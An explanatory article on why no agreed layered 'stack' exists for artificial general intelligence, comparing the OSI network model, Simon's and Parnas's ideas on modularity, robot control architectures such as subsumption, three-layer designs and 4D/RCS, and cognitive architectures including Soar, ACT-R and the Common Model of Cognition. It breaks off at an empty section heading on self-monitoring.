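# Layered architectures for artificial general intelligence, and why none is agreed

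## What is a stack, and what would an agreed one for AGI have to settle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Researchers have drawn up plans for such a system for decades, and most divide it into parts for functions such as perception, memory, planning, language and control of a body. Many arrange the parts in layers, each using the one below through a defined interface, a design engineers call a stack. Nearly everyone who works on computer networks learns the same stack, but AGI has no comparable one. A cognitive architecture specifies the fixed structures of a mind, such as its memories and its decision cycle, and how they work together. Sukhobokov, Belousov and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI*, counted 42 cognitive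 architectures aimed at AGI. None had all the functional blocks that they thought an agent close to AGI would need, so they proposed another.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It multiplies its input by some of these numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats this many times. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

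On its own, an LLM takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces output of the same kinds. To get other work done, developers surround it with software called a harness, which selects the model's input, stores information between calls, runs tools the model requests, such as a web search, and calls the model again with the result. Together, the model and harness can form an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. Agents are older than LLMs, and *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* links current LLM frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangChain to the "belief–desire–intention" designs of earlier AI, which already had layered reasoning loops. In that account, LLMs add flexible reasoning to the structure and control of the classical designs.

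### Layers in a computer network

The textbook example of a stack is the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model. ISO/IEC publishes it as standard 7498-1 and ITU (1994) as Recommendation X.200, and both texts include a section on the principles for choosing its seven layers. From bottom to top, these are the physical, data link, network, transport, session, presentation and application layers. Each layer offers a service to the one above, which depends on what the service is but not on how the lower layer provides it.

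Suppose a laptop requests a web page. The browser writes a request in the form that web servers expect. Transport software cuts the request into numbered pieces and resends any piece that goes missing. Network software puts an address on each piece, and the bottom layers of the stack carry the pieces by radio or cable to the next machine on the route. If the owner turns off the Wi-Fi and plugs in a cable, those bottom layers change, but nobody has to rewrite the browser.

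Microsoft's documentation page *OSI Layers* describes each layer as an independent module and says that "in theory" an engineer can replace the protocol at any layer without affecting the layers above or below. It also gives five design principles. Designers should add a layer only where they need another level of abstraction, give it a well-defined function, and choose that function with internationally standardised protocols in mind. They should place boundaries where the least information has to cross, and use enough layers to keep distinct functions separate but not so many that the architecture becomes unwieldy.

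In practice, a change at the bottom of a stack can hurt performance further up. TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, has traditionally treated a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slowed down. That is usually the right response on a cable, but on a radio link the packet may have been lost to interference, in which case slowing down doesn't help. The internet's protocols also don't match the seven OSI layers exactly, since the session and presentation layers have no clear counterpart. Network engineers still share a small number of interfaces that everybody builds to, above all the format of an internet packet.

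Four properties make this arrangement useful, and together they form a test for any proposed AGI stack:

1. The layers have an order. Each one uses the layers below it and can run without the layers above.
2. The interfaces are narrow. A short, fixed specification covers everything that passes between two layers.
3. The parts are replaceable. Engineers can change the inside of one layer and leave the others as they are.
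4. Engineers can test each layer separately. They can state what it should do and check that it does so without the rest of the system.

### Why weak links between parts matter

The reasoning behind these properties is older than OSI. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems, from cells to business firms, consist of parts that have parts of their own. He called such systems hierarchies, whether or not one subsystem commands another.

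Part of Simon's answer is a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in a single run, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the unit in his hands when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes one of his small assemblies about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch, though he did not take this figure seriously as a number for biology. He concluded that complex things appear much faster where stable intermediate forms exist, and that the complex things around us are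 therefore mostly hierarchies.

His second argument bears more directly on interfaces. It uses the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The rate *r<sub>ij</sub>* at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j*, per degree of temperature difference, is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, at most a small number *ε* for cubicles on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. In a matrix of these rates, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable.

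It follows mathematically that each room's behaviour is approximately independent of the other rooms over a short period, and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have reached almost the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

This is the best general reason to expect properties 2 and 4 to go together. If little crosses a boundary, an engineer can study one side alone and replace the other with a summary. But the two sides are only approximately independent, and they become less so over longer periods. A component that passes a one-minute test may still drift over days of operation under the influence of everything it connects to.

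Near-decomposability is also a demanding condition. Simon granted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems meet it, though he thought it common in nature. One of his own examples, the economy, fits only with an adjustment, because consumption is strongly linked to most other subsystems. An AGI design with one shared memory that every component reads and writes would have the same problem. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his later writing, identifies causal non-linearity as a further difficulty. In a linear system like the building, a weak link has a weak effect, but in a non-linear system a small signal can make a component behave quite differently, so the amount that passes between two parts is a poor measure of how much one affects the other. A single word in an instruction to an LLM can have such an effect.

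### Choosing where to cut

Simon's argument concerns systems that already have weak links, and gives less help to a designer who must decide where to put them. The computer scientist David Parnas took up that problem in software. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for the same small program. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically.

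The first design follows the order of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, the next makes the shifted versions, the next sorts them and the last prints them, while a master module runs the four in sequence. All four working modules depend on how the data are stored in memory. In the second design, each module hides one decision from the rest. For example, only the line-storage module depends on how the program stores text, and the other modules request each character from it by line, word and position in the word. Parnas then listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to revise, and worked out which modules each revision would affect.

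| Decision revised | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One module changes | One module changes |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | Every module changes | Only line storage changes |
| Packing characters four to a machine word | Every module changes | Only line storage changes |
| Keeping an index of shifted lines instead of the lines themselves | The shifting, sorting and output modules are all affected | Only the shifting module changes |
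| Sorting everything once, in advance | Sorting and output are both affected | Only the sorting module changes |

Both programs work, and Parnas noted that they might even be identical once assembled into machine code. They differ in how people can divide up, understand and alter them. He called the principle behind the second design information hiding, and concluded that it is almost always a mistake to start dividing a system from a flowchart of its steps. He proposed that designers instead start from the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each its own module.

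This is modest evidence, because the example is a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and Parnas said that his view of the second design as easier to understand was a subjective judgment. He also admitted that narrow interfaces make modules call each other often, which slows the program. To recover the speed, a tool may have to merge the code so thoroughly that the boundaries are no longer clear in the finished program. Still, the argument applies to the many diagrams of intelligent systems that run from perception to planning to action. These are flowcharts, which may correctly describe the order of events and still be a poor guide to what engineers can replace.

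The requirement of separate testing comes from a 1970 textbook by Richard Gauthier and Stephen Pont, which Parnas quotes. In their account of modular programming, programmers test each module independently and can later trace errors to particular modules.

Order is a separate requirement. For Parnas, a program has a hierarchy if the relation "uses" or "depends upon" contains no loops, so that some parts sit at the bottom and depend on nothing else. Engineers can then remove the upper levels, keep something useful, and build a different top on it. (Simon's definition of hierarchy is broader and requires only parts within parts.) Parnas insisted that a system can have this order even when its interfaces expose many design decisions, and that it can also have clean modules that are all on one level. An AGI proposal can therefore pass the first part of the test and fail the second, and a neat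 vertical diagram is not evidence that it passes either part.

### Four different things that people draw as layers

Much of the confusion about AGI stacks arises because the same picture, a column of boxes, serves for things of quite different kinds.

Some columns show the functional parts of a mind, with boxes for components such as perception, memory, planning and motor control. A column of this kind represents the claim that an intelligent system has these parts and that they depend on one another in a certain way. The 42 architectures that Sukhobokov and colleagues counted are of this kind, and an agreed AGI stack would be too, if one existed.

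Other columns show levels of description. The vision researcher David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full explanation of an information-processing system needs three levels. The first covers what the system computes and why, the second covers the representation and procedure it uses, and the third covers how physical hardware carries out that procedure. A cash register, for example, does addition using decimal digits and a rule for carrying, which gears or transistors implement. Allen Newell's paper *The Knowledge Level* (1982) described a longer series of levels for computers, from electronic devices through circuits and logic to programs and symbols. At the top he put a knowledge level, where an observer predicts an agent's actions from its goals and knowledge, assuming it picks actions it knows will serve those goals.

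These levels all describe the same machine. Nobody can remove the middle one and keep the others, and a system's knowledge does not send messages to its transistors the way a browser sends them to the network software below it. A level can be replaced only in the weaker sense that different hardware can run the same procedure. Two researchers may therefore both present three layers of intelligence without disagreeing, even if one means three components and the other means three ways to describe a single component.

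A third kind of column shows the infrastructure used to build and run AI, with chips and data centres at the bottom, then software, data and trained models, and applications on top. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Stack is similar. The rough outline of this stack is fairly settled, judging by commercial practice more than by any document. Different companies work at different layers and sell to one another. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, runs on chips from several makers. A company that sells an application can rent a model from one developer, send it text and receive text back, and later switch to another developer's model with limited changes to its own code, although it will have to check how the new model behaves.

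Published diagrams of this stack still differ. Liang (2025), inspired by the OSI model, proposes seven layers in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*: physical, link, neural network, context, agent, orchestrator and application. Liang, an engineer at the chip company MediaTek, presents this as a conceptual framework and says that it does not prescribe how to build anything. It is one person's proposal and does not show that the field agrees, but it does show roughly where agreement ends. The bottom three layers cover processors, the links that join thousands of them into one machine, and the neural networks that run there. The context layer manages the text and other data that the model receives, and here the diagram moves from infrastructure towards the workings of a mind.

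The next layer up, the agent layer, contains memory, reasoning and planning, tool use, action, the handling of images and sound, and safety controls, all in an unordered list. Nearly everything that a functional stack would have to arrange is therefore in this one layer. The interfaces at this level are also unsettled. Liang names four protocols or frameworks for connecting agents, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and IBM, and describes them as under active development. Safety rules appear both in the agent layer and in the orchestrator layer above it, which coordinates several agents. Liang also points out that a model's output goes back into its context and influences what it produces next. This loop doesn't change the order of the layers, since a model will run on whatever text it receives, but an engineer who wants to know how the system will behave has to test the model and context together.

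Finally, a neural network has numbered layers, often dozens of them. Each takes a list of numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes on a new list. These layers resemble a stack in that their order is strict and the lists have a fixed length, but nobody has specified what the numbers in the lists should mean. Training adjusts all the layers together, and an engineer has no separate specification to test layer 17 against. A layer 17 from another network of the same shape would fit but would almost certainly produce nonsense. A "layer" in this sense is a step in a calculation, and its number doesn't indicate whether the network perceives, remembers or plans there.

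### What agreement would require

The designers of OSI knew that their system had to move data between machines built by different organisations. An AGI stack has no such agreed purpose. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence*, surveys several positions on what AGI is, only some of which tie it to human-level performance. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* describes a vague consensus on reproducing intelligence as a whole in computers, and two shared convictions, that an AGI should work in various domains and that it should have many cognitive functions. It adds that current projects do not aim at exactly the same goal. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports no academic consensus on what would qualify as AGI or on how best to achieve it. Agreement on a list of capabilities would not be enough to define a stack, because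 such a list does not specify how the system is organised internally.

If researchers did agree on the goal, they would next have to decide which functions should have their own layer. Planning, for example, might be a separate component, or a sufficiently good language model might do it while producing text. Parnas advised drawing boundaries around the decisions most likely to change, which requires some shared expectation of what will change.

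An agreed stack would also need a standard form for what passes between components. Text is easy for people to inspect, and nearly any LLM can take it in, but it may leave out much of what a camera or a robot arm registers. The lists of numbers inside a neural network can hold more, but usually only a network trained together with that one can use them. The dependencies between layers would also have to run one way, and it is far from obvious that they do. What a person notices depends on what the person is trying to do, so a perception layer may need information from the planning layer that is supposed to rest on it.

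Tests are perhaps the hardest item to settle. A transport protocol succeeds if every piece of the message arrives in the right order. Success is harder to define for a planner, because the quality of a plan depends on the goal, the system's beliefs about the world and what its other parts can carry out. An engineer testing a planner alone has to supply stand-ins for all three, and the planner may behave differently with the real components.

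### Slavin's three layers and five levels

Slavin's (2023) model is closer in form to a general AGI stack than most published models. *An architectural approach to modeling artificial general intelligence*, published in *Heliyon*, borrows a method that analysts generally use to model companies' information systems. The model has five levels in three layers. The bottom layer is technological and has levels for entropy and process. The relationship layer, which is responsible for the AI's behaviour, has a social and a linguistic level. The social level covers the system's standing as a subject that makes decisions independently and answers for them. General intelligence enters at the top layer, whose only level is actualisation, where the AGI's task is to identify itself and understand its place. Slavin hypothesises that a limited life cycle is an important condition for actualisation.

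On paper, Slavin's model puts its layers in order and links the components of each upper layer to those of the lower ones. Whether this is order in Parnas's sense depends on whether the lower layers would work without the upper ones. That is plausible for the technological layer, because many AI systems already run without any grasp of their own place in the world. It is harder to say for the two middle layers, because the abstract does not specify whether the social layer needs language or language needs a social setting.

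Slavin's model does badly on narrow interfaces. It connects all the components of each upper layer to components below, and the abstract doesn't specify the form of what passes along these connections. A strict stack of five levels has four interfaces, one between each pair of neighbours. If a level may connect to any level beneath it, the number can rise to ten. In Simon's terms, the model has entries outside the diagonal blocks but doesn't specify whether they are small. An engineer would need to know this before treating any one level on its own.

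This makes the levels harder to replace. To substitute a different linguistic level, an engineer would have to know what the levels around it require, and the abstract does not specify this. The entropy and process levels also seem more like two ways to describe a working machine than two parts of it. If so, the model mixes levels of description with functional components, and some of its levels are not parts that could be replaced.

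The levels are also hard to test separately. The abstract gives no measure of whether a system has identified itself or understood its place, and an evaluator could hardly examine a social level in isolation to judge whether a system answers for its decisions. The life-cycle hypothesis is the most testable claim of the five levels, since one could in principle build two systems that differ only in whether their operation has an end. But a limited lifespan belongs to the whole system, so even that experiment would not test the actualisation level on its own.

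## Which layers did robotics and cognitive science propose?

Researchers in robotics and cognitive science have built layered designs that run, so we can judge them by more than a diagram. Roboticists mostly used layers to make machines react in time. Cognitive scientists wanted a small set of mechanisms that could account for human thought, and they divided the mind by kinds of memory more than by speed. Researchers in the two fields still disagree about whether planning needs its own component.

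One example makes the designs easier to compare. A robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of an office, and halfway there a person steps into its path. The robot should stop or swerve at once, find a way round, and still come back with the cup.

Until about 1985, most AI researchers would have given this robot a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system, working in that order. Gat (1998) describes the problems with this "sense-plan-act" approach in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, so the cup robot's plan might fail in an office where people were moving around. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot still carried out the remaining steps, even though they no longer suited the situation, and researchers sometimes had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button.

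### Brooks's subsumption architecture

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology abandoned this sequence. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the control system by what the robot does and listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders without hitting anything, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it also makes maps, and at level 4 it notices changes. Only at level 5 does it reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them, such as fetching a cup. At level 6 it makes plans that change the world, and at level 7 it reasons about how objects behave.

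Engineers build level 0 first, debug it thoroughly and never alter it. They then add level 1 to the working robot, and add higher levels in the same way. Each layer consists of small programs that send short messages along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires. The programs share no memory, and nothing confirms that a message has arrived, so messages often get lost. A higher layer takes control by interfering with a lower layer's wires. It can inhibit an output, which blocks that output's messages for a set time, or suppress an input, which replaces the usual message with its own. The lower layer keeps running in both cases and has no information about the layers above it.

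The robot in the 1986 paper had no arm, so fetching a cup would take further layers, but the existing ones can respond when the person steps in. When the sonar sensors detect something close, the Collide program at level 0 finds an object dead ahead and sends a halt signal to the program that drives the robot forward. Feelforce, also at level 0, treats every nearby obstacle as pushing the robot away. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so it is four times as strong at one metre as at two. At level 1, the Avoid program combines this push with the heading it receives from above and steers the robot round the person. The level 2 program steering for the cup's location receives no message about the person, only a running total of the robot's actual movements. From this it can work out that the robot has strayed and send a corrected heading.

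Something close to this happened in the laboratory. Brooks reported that when people walked in front of the robot, it made a detour and still reached its original goal. But this tested only the lowest levels. Levels 0 and 1 worked, and level 2 relied on sonar because the vision program wasn't finished. The robot had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks added that the people moving around it had been careful to move slowly.

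The most capable subsumption robot was Herbert, which looked for soda cans in an office and collected them. According to Gat, there is no record of Herbert completing the task flawlessly, and by 1998 no later subsumption robot had matched it. Gat quotes an explanation from Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had experimented with the architecture. They said that upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently, and even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle means redesigning the whole controller. They also thought that ranking one behaviour above another was sometimes artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes win. The lower one should win, for example, when a person is in the robot's path. In the wiring that Brooks described, the robot stops because no higher layer has a connection that overrides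 the halt signal, and anyone who adds a layer has to avoid creating one.

Subsumption's layers have a real order, since the lower ones run without the upper ones and engineers can test the robot after adding each layer. But the layers are hard to replace individually. Although the wires between them carry little data, they connect to the inside of the layer below, so the design has almost no information hiding in Parnas's sense.

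### The three-layer architecture

Tooth, a 30 cm robot completed in 1989, searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. It ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Unlike the higher layers in subsumption, Tooth's gave the lower layers input or advice without overriding their results. Tooth and Rocky III, an outdoor robot with the same kind of control, ran many dozens of trials without failing, although Gat points out that Herbert had the more ambitious job because it used a vision system to find its cans. Giving Tooth or Rocky III a new task meant rewriting its control program.

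At least three research groups solved this problem in much the same way, working more or less independently. James Firby's 1989 thesis at Yale contains the earliest description of the result, which has three layers. Gat's version, ATLANTIS, names them the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. He explained the division by the information that each layer stores:

- The controller links sensors directly to motors and stores as little as possible. It runs simple behaviours such as following a wall, and must finish each round of calculation within a short fixed time.
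- The sequencer stores memories of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. It chooses which behaviour the controller should run and responds when one fails, but it does not search through possible futures.
- The deliberator works with predictions about the future. It does the slow calculations, such as planning a route, and the controller may switch behaviours several times before an answer arrives.

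Gat reasoned that stored information causes trouble when it no longer matches the world, as when a plan goes out of date. But a robot without memory has trouble too, because sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and make the wall seem to vanish. The architecture therefore stores memories and predictions, but outside the part that must react immediately. Gat also required the controller to "fail cognizantly", meaning that a behaviour need not always succeed but should detect when it has failed, so that the layers above can respond.

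One of the robots with this design was Alfred, a cylinder twelve inches across that took part in a 1993 competition. Its controller treats the person in the way as an obstacle. It slows the robot if the obstacle is in an outer zone and stops it if the obstacle is in an inner zone. If the obstacle is clearly to one side, the controller turns the robot slowly towards the other side. If it is straight ahead, the controller does not turn the robot, because it has no information for choosing a direction, and the sequencer chooses instead. One of Alfred's methods was to turn one way and then the other, by gradually increasing angles, until the robot could move forward. The deliberator takes no part in this, and its map and route to the cup do not include the person. If the sequencer cannot get the robot past, it can request another route from the deliberator.

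Alfred was the only robot to complete the competition's coffee event, which involved working out where it was in a maze, searching for a coffeepot and delivering it. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. This is good evidence that the division helps engineers build working robots quickly, but the task was narrower than it sounds. Alfred had a complete and accurate map of the maze, and it had to be told when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor that could detect one.

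The boundaries between the layers were also not always firm. Gat thought that backing away after a collision belonged in the sequencer, but he put it in the controller because the strain on the motors had to be relieved at once. Designs with the same three components also differed in which one was in charge. In 3T, a version based on Firby's work, the planner hands plans to the sequencer, while in ATLANTIS the sequencer controls the planner and sends it questions.

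Gat presented the three layers as a reflection of the algorithms that had worked on robots so far and did not claim that they followed from any theory. "Fast" and "slow" were relative to how quickly the surroundings changed. If the planner were fast enough, it could run inside the controller, and the design would revert to sense-plan-act. Alfred's deliberator could search every possibility because the maze was small. Gat also acknowledged that the architecture largely ignored sensor processing, learning and world modelling, the functions that a robot in an unfamiliar office would need most.

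### 4D/RCS, from motors to a battalion

The most elaborate robot hierarchy did include world modelling, at every level. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes a reference design by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for military vehicles. The design combines NIST's Real-time Control System with a German approach to machine vision. It is a hierarchy of nodes, nearly all with the same internal structure.

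Each node has a database with its own picture of the world. Sensory processing compares incoming data with what the world model predicts, and any difference updates the database. To choose an action, behaviour generation proposes several plans, the world model simulates their results, and value judgment scores them for cost, risk and benefit. The node then carries out the best plan and corrects for deviations as it goes. In its simplest mathematical form, the correction is

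*u* = *u<sub>ff</sub>* + *G*(*x*\* − *x<sub>d</sub>*)

where *u* is the action, *u<sub>ff</sub>* is the action the plan called for, *x*\* is the predicted state of the world, *x<sub>d</sub>* is the desired state, and *G* determines the direction and strength of the response to any gap between them. If a vehicle is drifting off its path, for instance, the second term adjusts the steering without a new plan.

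What distinguishes the levels is how far ahead they plan and how much of the world they cover. These are the figures that Albus and colleagues give for a notional army battalion:

| Level | Plans ahead | Makes a new plan about every | Range of its map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 24 hours | 2 hours | at least 100 km |
| Company | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 30 km |
| Platoon | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 10 km |
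| Section (a group of vehicles) | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 2 km |
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 500 m |
| Subsystem (such as mobility) | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds | 50 m |
| Primitive (such as steering and braking) | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 5 m |
| Servo (individual motors) | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | no map |

The horizons grow by a factor of about ten per level at the bottom and about five at the top. The maps get coarser as range grows, from a resolution of 4 cm at the primitive level to 30 m at the section level, so plans at every level have roughly the same number of steps. No node has to consider a large area in fine detail. The designers argued that this let them add levels without overloading any one node.

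A cup-fetching robot with the bottom four levels would handle the person mainly at the subsystem level. The sensors detect an object two metres ahead, which appears on the short-range maps. Within about half a second, the subsystem level plans a new five-second path around it. The primitive level turns that path into changes of speed and direction, and the servo level adjusts the motors every 5 milliseconds without representing a person or even a room. The vehicle level keeps its plan to reach the cup. If the person blocks the only gap between two desks, the lower levels cannot correct the error, so they pass it up to the vehicle level, which searches for another route. Unlike in subsumption, the higher level has access to the reason for the robot's delay, because the world models at different levels exchange information.

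Above the vehicle level, the hierarchy follows the army's chain of command, and a human officer or a machine can fill any node. Radio contact is often unreliable, so each vehicle also carries surrogate nodes for its commanders. When the vehicle is out of contact, these nodes estimate what the commanders would order.

NIST developed the design for the US Army's Demo III programme, which tested it on experimental vehicles. *4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Albus, 2002) reports that the vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of difficult ground without human help, and that at night they were faster and more reliable there than human drivers. However, some became hopelessly trapped, operators occasionally had to stop one to prevent danger, and the vehicles treated clouds of dust as solid obstacles. *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior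 Development* (Albus and Barbera, 2006) reports that Army engineering tests of the same mobility technology in 2002 and 2003 showed that it met the standard for a prototype demonstration in a relevant environment.

The Demo III programme more or less fully implemented only the bottom three levels of planning and world modelling, whose longest horizon is five seconds, and partly implemented two levels of sensory processing. Cooperation between vehicles and plans that last for hours, which are closer to what AGI would require, were designed but not implemented. Albus, who led the work, concluded that Demo III had validated the basic principles of the architecture, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The 2002 paper also does not compare the vehicles with others that had the same sensors and a different architecture.

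The design does have some narrow interfaces. Each level accepts a fixed set of commands. For example, the vehicle level can tell the mobility subsystem to back up, or to follow a road to a position at a given speed in a given lane. An engineer could rewrite the mobility subsystem without changing these commands. Commands and status reports pass only between a node and its immediate superior or subordinates, but Albus writes that the network for exchanging other information could in principle connect every node to every other. So although the chain of command is a tree, replacing a node could affect all the nodes that use its information, wherever they are in the tree.

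### Soar

Designers of cognitive architectures ask what fixed mechanisms a mind needs if the rest is to come from knowledge, rather than how quickly each part must respond. According to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019), John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982. Researchers still develop it. Soar has a working memory for the current situation and three long-term memories: procedural memory for if-then rules, semantic memory for facts, and episodic memory for past experiences.

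Soar runs by repeating a decision cycle, which *Score* (2023) divides into five phases:

1. Input brings new perceptions into working memory.
2. In elaboration, rules whose conditions match the situation add to its description and suggest operators, which are possible next steps. The phase ends when no more rules can fire.
3. In the decision phase, Soar compares the suggested operators by their preferences and chooses one.
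4. Application carries out that operator. Rules can add to the description of a situation, but only an operator can modify what is already there.
5. Output sends any commands to the outside world.

Suppose Soar controls the cup robot and the person is standing still in a corridor. Soar's rules propose waiting, passing on the left or passing on the right. If another rule prefers the wider side, Soar chooses it and the cycle continues. If no rule favours any of the three, Soar has reached an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of impasse as a tie, a conflict, a rejection and a missing choice. Soar then automatically creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to resolve the impasse. Inside the substate, the same decision cycle can try each option on a copy of the situation, find that the left side leads to a dead end, and return a preference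 for the right, which breaks the tie and lets the robot move.

Soar also learns from the episode through chunking, which identifies the features of the situation that led to the answer and compiles them into a new rule. The next time the robot meets a person in a similar corridor, the rule supplies the preference immediately and no impasse arises. If Soar gets stuck inside a substate, it creates another below it, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that in theory this nesting can continue indefinitely.

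Soar's nested substates are temporary and are not separate components, although they look like a stack in a diagram. Soar creates a substate when it lacks the knowledge to choose what to do next, and removes it once it has an answer. All substates use the same memories and the same processing cycle. Soar therefore plans a route within its ordinary cycle, whereas a robot engineer would put route planning in a separate deliberator.

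This was Soar's most impressive result, because one mechanism accounts for habit, planning and the gradual change from planning to habit. Its weakness is that a substate can resolve an impasse only if the agent already has relevant rules or facts, and people usually have to write the first ones by hand. Learning could also slow Soar down, as Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990, because some learned rules took a long time to match against working memory. Later matching methods, however, let it handle more than 100,000 rules.

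Recent projects have turned to large language models (LLMs) for the missing knowledge. *NL2GenSym* uses them to generate Soar rules from ordinary language. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, an agent that reaches an impasse sends a description of it to an LLM, and chunking turns the reply into a permanent rule. This avoids the need to write rules by hand, but a mistaken reply can also become permanent.

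### ACT-R

John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed ACT-R to explain human behaviour, including how long people take and what mistakes they make. It has separate modules for functions such as vision, hand movement, goals and memory for facts. Each module has a buffer, a slot that can hold one item, and the rules that control behaviour can use only what is in the buffers. A visual module may be analysing a whole scene, but the rules have access to only one object at a time.

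In the cup example, the goal buffer would contain the task of fetching the cup and the visual buffer would contain the person. A rule that matches this combination fires and places a request to stop in the motor buffer. Another rule may then request an alternative route from memory, and when the route appears in the retrieval buffer, a third rule can act on it. Only one rule fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds, so the sequence can be used to predict how long a person would take to respond. The rules leave limb movement to the motor module, so a real robot would still need a fast controller underneath.

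Retrieval from memory has its own timing. ACT-R assigns each stored fact an activation, which rises with use and fades afterwards. Leaving aside the effect of context, the standard equation is

*B* = ln(*t*<sub>1</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + *t*<sub>2</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + …)

where each *t* is the time since one use of the fact. Retrieval time is proportional to *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>. If the robot last used the alternative route 100 seconds ago, and only then, the sum is 0.1. If it used the route four times at about that point, the sum is 0.4, and retrieval takes a quarter as long. A fact whose activation is too low does not come back at all.

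Buffers of this size are about the narrowest interfaces in any of these designs. Soar's working memory, by contrast, is a network of linked items with no limit on their number, and only part of it consists of buffers, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains. ACT-R's restriction makes its predictions about people easier to test, and researchers have compared its models with human timing data in many experiments. But most of those models cover a single task, using rules that a researcher wrote for it, and having many accurate models of separate tasks is not the same as having one system that can do them all.

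### What the Common Model of Cognition agrees on

The nearest thing to an agreed design is now known as the Common Model of Cognition. It comes from *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), in which Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who had built rival architectures, described what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common. Sigma, the newest of the three, handles symbols and probabilities in a single mathematical framework.

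It has a working memory at the centre, a procedural memory for skills, a declarative memory for facts, and modules for perception and motor control. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, describe working memory as the hub for most of the traffic between the others. Declarative memory can examine and change only its own buffer there, while procedural memory can examine and change everything. The 2017 paper added sixteen assumptions about how the parts operate, which fall into four groups:

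| Group | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Structure and processing | (1) The architecture aims for reasonable decisions with limited resources, and does not guarantee the best ones. (2) It has a small number of modules, none specific to one task. (3) Much of the processing happens in parallel, within modules and between them. (4) Behaviour still proceeds one choice at a time, in a cycle of about 50 milliseconds in humans. (5) Complex behaviour comes from many such cycles, without a separate module for planning. |
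| Memory | (6) Long-term memories hold symbols with numbers attached, such as how recently the system used an item. (7) Working memory carries information between all the modules. (8) Procedural memory controls the whole system by changing working memory. (9) Declarative memory supplies facts. |
| Learning | (10) The system can learn anything that its long-term memories hold. (11) It learns gradually, as a side effect of what it does. (12) It acquires skills through reward and by combining steps into new rules. (13) It acquires facts and adjusts the numbers attached to them. (14) More complex learning combines these simpler kinds. |
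| Perception and movement | (15) Perception places symbols in its own buffers in working memory. (16) Motor control turns the symbols in its buffers into actions. |

The Common Model's fifth assumption conflicts directly with the design of three-layer robots, which have a deliberator because planning is slow. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because the Common Model describes how people plan, and people can usually stop to think for a few seconds safely. For a robot that has to keep moving while it plans, a separate planning process is an obvious safeguard. An AGI that ran thousands of tasks at once would be even less like a person.

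Rosenbloom and colleagues claim only that the model represents an evolving consensus on what a human-like mind must have. They include only necessary features, so the model may lack things that a complete mind needs, and it does not have to be implementable as it stands. It does not yet specify what happens inside perception and motor control, where a robot's designer would have most of the work to do. Researchers have proposed adding emotion and metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, but there is no consensus on either.

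### Is self-monitoring a layer of its own?

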